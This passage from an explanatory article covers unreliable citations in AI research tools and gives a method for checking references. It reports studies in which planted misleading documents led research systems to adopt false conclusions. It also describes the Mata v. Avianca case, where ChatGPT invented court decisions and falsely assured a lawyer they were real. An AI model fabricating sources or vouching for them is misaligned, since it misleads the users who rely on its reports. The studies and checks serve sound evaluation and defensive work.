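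This would explain why so many citations lead to pages that are on topic but lack the fact. However, the irrelevant documents in this test seem to have been about other subjects, so a matching name nearly always meant that the document contained the answer. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. The researchers also studied only one small model and did not trace how it produces the answer.

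The parts of the network they found do influence citing. Strengthening them by 20 percent restored more than 90 percent of missing citations in simple questions about one document, and weakening a related set removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. When questions needed facts from several documents, the model cited exactly the right ones in only 0.1 percent of answers. Strengthening the same parts raised this to 2.4 percent, so what helps with one document does little to help with several.

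### Memory can also help

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) found it too simple to blame unsupported citations on models relying too much on parametric memory and ignoring what they have just read, another common explanation. They had two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, write reports from up to 15 documents. An AI judge classed 31 percent of the smaller model's citations as unsupported and 19 percent of the larger one's.

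The researchers measured the network's activity as it wrote each citation number, including the strength of the components that mainly apply stored knowledge. In both models, this was higher for correct citations than for bad ones, the opposite of what would be expected if memory were the problem. In the smaller model, those components also agreed more closely with the ones that read the documents when the citation was correct. This pattern was less consistent in the larger model.

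Dassen and colleagues interpret this association as the model using its memory to confirm what it reads. Well-known facts might also be easier to remember and to find in the documents, which would produce the same association even if memory didn't help. Either way, telling a model to ignore its memory may not improve its citations.

These signals do not yet reliably identify unsupported citations. The best detector for the larger model caught 69 percent of them, but only a third of the citations it flagged were unsupported. The researchers also planted a false citation in their introduction, citing Shakespeare's sonnets in support of a sentence about trust. They disclosed it at the end to show how easily readers overlook a false citation that looks plausible.

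### Losing track of sources between agents

Many deep-research systems divide the work among several agents. One might summarise search results, another write research notes, and a third, the orchestrator, assemble the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three such open-source systems. They compared samples of each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, and counted it as a mistake when the agent added unsupported information or failed to pass on the necessary citations.

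Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9 to 14.9 percent of sentences. In the AI-Q system, the agent that summarised all the documents from a search together made mistakes in 62.0 percent. This is better evidence for overload than the number of tool calls, though the systems also differ in other ways.

Model capability does not explain the pattern. In MS-Agent, GPT-5 nano summarised single documents and made mistakes in 0.9 percent of sentences, while the more capable GPT-5 mini wrote whole chapters from many notes and made mistakes in 61.6 percent.

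The researchers traced 84.7 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, the last stage, even though the agent that wrote the research notes made mistakes more often. Many of the bad notes never reached the report. About 31 percent of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported information, and the rest were citation problems, such as using uncited notes or leaving out one of the sources a sentence needed.

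Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it original excerpts instead of rewritten notes. These changes raised the share of supported claims by about 5 percentage points without making the reports worse. The measurements are approximate, since the AI judge matched human reviewers on only 76 percent of 50 sentences.

### Misleading pages

Even when a source supports the claim it is cited for, the source itself may be unreliable. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested what happens when a research system finds a convincing page with a false conclusion. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it, styled as papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts from invented institutions. They added these documents to the search results of two open-source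 research systems, each tested with three models.

None of the reports adopted the false conclusions without the documents, but an average of 54.7 percent did with one document. The researchers counted only reports that endorsed the conclusion, not those that merely mentioned or rejected it. Adding more documents made little difference, and the average never went above 61 percent.

The document's style mattered more than the standing of the institution behind it. Reports adopted the false conclusion in 61.0 percent of cases when the document looked like a research paper, and in 37.5 percent when it looked like a social media post. Moving the document up or down the search results had almost no effect. Adoption rose from 40.5 percent when the document was added at the start of the research to 85.5 percent when it was added just before the system wrote the report, probably because the system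 then had no time left to find contrary evidence.

Google's deep research also adopted the false conclusion, in 27 percent of reports when given one document and 54 percent when given three. The rate was 8 percent when three documents came from institutions with little authority. The researchers could not change Google's search results, so they supplied the documents as the user's files, which the system may give more weight than search results.

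These rates are for systems that were given a misleading page, so they do not show how often this happens on the open web. *DRNoise* (2026), a separate test, found a similar weakness. Agents that had solved a task correctly sometimes submitted a false value after researchers added one misleading document.

The models often accepted a false document's conclusion during a long research task, even though they could recognise the document as misleading when asked to check it. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search had all judged misleading, and three of those models also ran the research systems.

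Telling one of the systems to verify important claims during research reduced adoption from 60–76 percent to 37–57 percent, depending on the model. Having another agent check the finished report instead reduced it to 20–58 percent. Using both methods worked best for two of the models, but left adoption at 62 percent for the third, higher than with either method alone. The checking agent searched the same collection of pages, so it could find the false document again and treat it as confirmation.

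## How to check the sources a model gives

The best place to check a reference is outside the model, in registries and indexes of published work. The checks below run from quickest to slowest, and an invented source often fails within the first minute or two.

1. Open the link or look up the DOI, and see whether it leads to the work that the reference describes.
2. Search for the exact title, in quotation marks, in an index such as Crossref, PubMed or Google Scholar. For a book, use a library catalogue.
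3. Compare the authors, the year and the journal or publisher with the record.
4. Find the passage that should support the claim, and read what comes before and after it.
5. Decide whether the source is good enough. Did its authors do the research, or are they repeating someone else's result? Has the journal retracted it?

*BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks citations automatically in almost the same order, except that it looks for retracted and outdated sources before reading the text. Checking for retractions early makes sense because publishers usually put the notice at the top of the article's page, where a reader will see it during the first check.

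### A real reference

Suppose a chat model writes that 43 percent of ChatGPT's references contain errors. It cites "Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT", a 2023 article by William Walters and Esther Wilder in *Scientific Reports*, and gives a DOI.

The DOI opens an article with the cited title, and a title search finds the same article. The authors, year and journal also match, so the reference is correct.

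The fourth check shows that the article's figure of 43 percent applies only to GPT-3.5 references that exist. As Rao and colleagues summarise the results, 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references were entirely fabricated, and 43 percent of the rest had substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number. Those errors therefore affected about 19 percent of all its references (43 percent of the remaining 45 percent), and about 74 percent were either fabricated or substantially wrong. The article is real and contains the 43 percent figure, but it does not support the model's sentence.

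Walters and Wilder ran the test themselves, so the article is a primary source. But it covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it can't support a claim about the models people use now.

### A false reference

One of the best-documented false references is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a court decision that ChatGPT made up for a lawyer in New York. The lawyer's client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca, and in March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief that cited *Varghese* and several other decisions that do not exist. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the judge's ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, explains how the court established that the decisions were fake.

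The brief cites *Varghese* as 925 F.3d 1339, meaning page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the Federal Reporter, which publishes US appeals court decisions. The citation works much like a DOI, and it leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, a case from a different court. The docket number, the court's own file number, belongs to yet another case.

The checks so far show only that the numbers were wrong, but checking the name shows that the case was invented. The clerk of the court that supposedly decided *Varghese* in 2019 confirmed that nobody of that name had been a party to a case there since electronic filing began in 2010. Searches for scholarly articles are rarely as conclusive, because no index lists all of them.

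A title search alone would have been misleading for another case in the same set, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, because the Supreme Court did decide a case with that name in 1996. The fake decision cites it as a 2008 appeals court case and gives a citation that belongs to a case about the Miccosukee Tribe. The real *Zicherman* is about damages after a relative's death and does not discuss the bankruptcy rule that the lawyers needed. Only the third check, comparing the court and the year, shows the mismatch.

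The fake text of *Varghese* also cites several real decisions under their correct names and numbers, and these citations fail only at the fourth check. For example, it attributes to *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* a quotation about the purpose of the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. The quotation is not in the decision and could hardly be, since the Supreme Court decided the case in January 1999 and the convention dates from May of that year.

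Scholarly references can fail in the same ways. In Morley's example, the DOI given for a thyroid study opens an unrelated article. A reader can catch this in a few seconds by comparing the title on the page with the title in the reference. If they don't match, the next step is to search for the title in the reference, because the study may be real and only the DOI wrong.

### What each result proves

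| Result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The link or DOI opens the right work | The source exists | Whether it supports the claim |
| The DOI opens a different work | The reference contains an error | Whether the work it describes exists |
| The link does not load | The page is not available there now | Whether it ever existed |
| The site refuses access | The site is running | Whether the page exists |
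| No index has the exact title | The work may not exist | Whether the indexes cover that kind of source |
| The title exists but other details differ | The reference is corrupt, or it describes another work | Which of the two |
| The passage states the claim | The citation is supported | Whether the claim is true |

A dead link is weak evidence of invention because real pages often disappear. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 were no longer accessible, and an older finding that more than 70 percent of the links in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer led to the original material. The Wayback Machine often has a copy, which the reader can also use for the fourth check.

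The type of error also helps show whether a link is dead. Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclear links in an automated browser and sorted the results by the error each link had first produced. Of the 383 links where the site had refused access, only 0.3 percent were dead. Nearly all of the 110 that had returned a "too many requests" error were live. But of the 65 where the software could not connect at all, 48 percent were dead. For most of the refused links, the browser still reached only a paywall or a block page, so the researchers could confirm that the site was running but not that the particular page existed.

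A failed title search is stronger evidence that a source was invented than a dead link is, especially for a recent journal article in English, which several indexes should list. It is weaker evidence when the source is a book chapter, a report or an article in a regional journal. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), which presents another automatic citation checker, criticises existing checkers for giving a yes-or-no verdict with no category for unresolved evidence. Readers can make the same mistake by treating a failed search as proof that a source was invented, although they still should not rely on a source they can't find.

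A fabricated source may appear in Google Scholar if enough people have cited it, because Google Scholar creates entries from other papers' bibliographies and marks them "[CITATION]". A record at the publisher or in a library catalogue is much better evidence that a source exists.

### Why asking the same model is a weak check

Screenshots that Mata's lawyer sent to the court show him asking ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and then whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT replied that the cases were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases.

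The model's answer was false, but it is unclear when the lawyer asked the question. In his first statement to the court, he presented the answer as reassurance he had relied on. In a later one, he said that he asked only after Judge Castel had threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

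By then the lawyer had evidence that should have counted for more than anything ChatGPT wrote. He testified that he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and couldn't find it, and that when Avianca's lawyers reported the same problem, he thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to access. But a decision with a page number in the Federal Reporter is published by definition.

Judge Castel then ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, and they submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. He called the legal analysis in the *Varghese* excerpt "gibberish". The excerpt begins with a claim over one man's death and continues with a different man who missed a flight because of overbooking. The lawyers had to pay $5,000, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. A model can invent a document as well as the reference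 to it, so a quotation that appears only in a chat is not evidence that the source exists.

That was ChatGPT in 2023, without web search. A current model with search can look up the title, and its answer is as reliable as the record it finds and links to. Without search, the model can draw only on the parametric memory that produced the reference. It may also treat the reference as an established fact because the reference is now in its context window.

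If a model has no search, a better question is who wrote the work, asked several times in separate chats. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun, Mackey and Kalai, 2024) tested this method and found that inconsistent answers were a sign of a fabricated reference. If three new chats attribute the same title to Smith and Lee, then to Garcia, then to Chen and Patel, the model is probably guessing. The chats have to be separate because a model that can see its first answer can copy it.

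This method works better than asking whether the source is real because it doesn't prompt the model to say yes. But it can make a false reference look real, because a model may give the same wrong authors every time, particularly if the reference appeared in its training text. It can also make a real but obscure paper look false, because the model may give inconsistent authors. In the Rutgers study, authors were the field that models most often got wrong. Agrawal and colleagues worked with models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. For one reference, a title search is quicker than three new chats and gives a better answer.

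### Correcting a bad citation

When the source is right but the details are wrong, the safest correction is to copy the details from the publisher's record. Asking a model to fix them is less reliable, even with search. Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search switched on, giving them the title and authors for each of 931 papers and asking for a full reference. The models got 83.6 percent of the individual details right, but only 50.9 percent of the references were correct in every detail. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, which suggests that the models still relied on memory.

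The researchers then fetched official records with a program that does not use a language model, and had the models revise their references against them. The share of fully correct references rose to 78.3 percent. When a model searched and revised in a single step, the gain was smaller, and the model damaged correct details more often (4.8 percent, compared with 0.8 percent when the steps were separate). Copying the record directly avoids the mistakes a model makes when revising, but records are sometimes wrong too, like the AugMix title on OpenReview.

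If the source does not support the claim, correcting the reference is not enough. In January 2026, a lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over who should pay legal fees in advance. The other side pointed out that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The next day, the lawyer filed a corrected version and admitted he had revised the original with a generative AI tool and had not verified the citations.

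The correction removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements, according to the judge's order to the lawyer and his firm in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026). For example, the new version still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that people who manage a company usually have financial interests aligned with it. *Perconti* is a real decision from 2002, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea. The edit turned a false quotation into an unsupported citation, which is harder to notice.

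In a letter to the court, the lawyer insisted that the decisions he cited "are real" and supported his arguments. But a decision can be real without supporting the argument it is cited for. To correct the brief, he would have had to reread each decision and, where it didn't support his claim, rewrite the sentence, find another source or drop the claim.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had used Perplexity Enterprise, a search product, while a junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations. He and the firm apologised and asked the court not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. Brinsa dates the final decision to 13 November. The judge fined the lawyer $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, according to the Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court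 fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

### Checking links automatically

Software can do the first check for a whole report. Rao and colleagues released a free tool, urlhealth, that tries each link and classes it as live if it loads. If the site returns a "page not found" error, the tool classes the link as dead when the Wayback Machine has a copy and as probably hallucinated when it doesn't. It leaves all other links undecided.

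In one paper, three models answered 435 questions with web search, using a tool that let them test and replace their own links before finishing. The paper's text and results table give different figures for the links that remained broken.

| Model | Broken links before (%) | After, in the text (%) | After, in the table (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20.2 |
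| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 19.7 |

The table's figures include both dead links and links the tool classed as probably hallucinated. Rao and colleagues report that the tool cut broken links to under 1 percent in all three models. For GPT-5.1, this seems to count only the dead links (0.6 percent) and omit the probably hallucinated ones (1.8 percent). Counting both gives 2.4 percent, which would still be a drop of 85 percent.

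Part of the drop may come from comparing different sets of links. In their main experiment, Rao and colleagues took the links from the search tools' records, which listed an average of 46 pages per question for GPT-5.1. With the checking tool, the same model gave 11 links. If the "before" figures come from those records, some of the broken links may never have appeared in an answer.

The tool also left 10 to 20 percent of the links undecided. Most of these probably work. If they were dead as often as the undecided links in the 600-link audit, they would add roughly 1 to 2 percentage points to each model's broken-link rate. So the real rates are probably somewhat above 1 percent, though still low.

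The tool needs a capable model. In an earlier trial, the small model GPT-5-nano ran the checks but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 probably hallucinated links remained, and 7.5 percent of the links in its final answers did not work.

Testing a link with urlhealth is only the first check, because a working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

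### Sources behind a paywall

The fourth check requires access to the source. The abstract is usually free and may be enough to check a simple claim. Many articles also have a free preprint or a copy on an author's website, although the text may differ from the published version. A library can often supply the rest.

Models find this difficult too. Li and colleagues built MisciteBench, a set of 6,350 false citations in 254 fields. For each field, they took a recent, highly cited paper and had a model write 25 sentences that misrepresent it in different ways, such as presenting a correlation as a cause. Another model and human experts reviewed the sentences. To succeed, a model being tested had to recognise the false citation and explain correctly what was wrong in at least one of three attempts.

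With the full text, GPT-5 succeeded on 92.1 percent of the citations. When Li and colleagues withheld the text and let it search the web, it succeeded on only 36.2 percent, the best result of any model they tested this way. This test also left out the subtler errors, so the real gap is probably larger. Because one success in three attempts was enough to count, GPT-5's average for a single attempt could be as low as 12 percent. Li and colleagues report that models often found incomplete extracts or another version of the paper, and then inferred more than those texts supported.

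Their own method scored much better, at 66 to 80 percent for the five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It uses freely available papers that cite the paywalled one, and does not use the web. It groups what those papers report about the source, gives more weight to influential papers, and compares the result with the claim. If fewer than six papers discuss the source, it gives no verdict.

A reader can do something similar by checking how later articles describe the source, but those articles may all repeat the same mistake. Li and colleagues cite an audit in which 39 percent of sampled biomedical citations were inaccurate, and they acknowledge that their method could reproduce a common misconception. MisciteBench also favours the method because its sources are highly cited, while an ordinary paper may not have six articles discussing it. Every item in the set is false, so the scores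 do not measure how often the method would reject a correct citation.

### How many citations to check

A deep-research report may have 40 citations, and few people will read 40 sources. Checking a random sample gives some idea of how reliable the report is. Suppose that 4 of the 40 are bad and a reader checks 5. The chance that all 5 are good is:

36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 = 0.57

The reader therefore finds at least one bad citation only 43 percent of the time. The table gives the same chance for other cases.

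| Bad citations out of 40 | Check 5 | Check 10 | Check 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 43% | 70% | 95% |
| 8 | 69% | 92% | More than 99% |

The last row is closest to the best results in tests of leading systems, where about one citation in five did not support the claim it was attached to. At that rate, checking 10 citations will nearly always turn up at least one problem.

A clean sample doesn't prove that the remaining citations are good. Even if 17 of the 40 citations were bad, 5 random checks would all come back clean about one time in 20. The sample also has to be random, because people tend to start at the top of the list, and in the Rutgers study the first two references in a list were the most accurate.

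Checking a sample of citations helps the reader judge the report as a whole, but it doesn't show whether a particular unchecked citation is sound. Suppose 4 of a report's 40 citations are bad, and the reader checks 10 that are all good. The 4 bad ones are then among the remaining 30, so 13 percent of the unchecked citations are bad, compared with 10 percent of the full list. Anyone who plans to repeat a particular claim or base a decision on it needs to check the citation for that claim.

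### Requests that make checking easier

The wording of a request can reduce the number of bad citations, though the evidence is better for some requests than for others.

| Request | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web first | Yes | Far fewer invented links in a medical study, though other tests still found some |
| Give fewer sources | Yes, mostly without search | Mixed: nine small models did better with 5 than with 15, but *GhostCite* found no consistent difference between 10, 20 and 30 |
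| Write "none found" if there is no good source | Partly | Models abstained more when the prompt stated a penalty for errors, but still guessed too often |
| Quote the passage that supports each claim | Indirectly | Software that copies passages from a document prevents misquotation, but a model's own quotation can be false |

Asking for fewer sources also saves the reader checking time, whatever its effect on the error rate. "Up to three" is better than "exactly three", because a model asked for exactly three sources can't give fewer without disobeying the prompt. In a small study by Davis and Mahmoud, stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references.

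Asking for a passage is useful mainly because the reader can open the page and search for the quoted words, which makes the fourth check faster. If the words are there, the reader still has to read the sentences around them. If they are not, the model may have paraphrased, read another version or made them up. This only works when the model has searched and the reader opens the source, because Mata's lawyers also had passages, which ChatGPT had invented.

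A request that combines all four might be: "Search the web and give me up to three sources for this claim. Quote the sentence in each that supports it. If you don't find one, write 'none found'."
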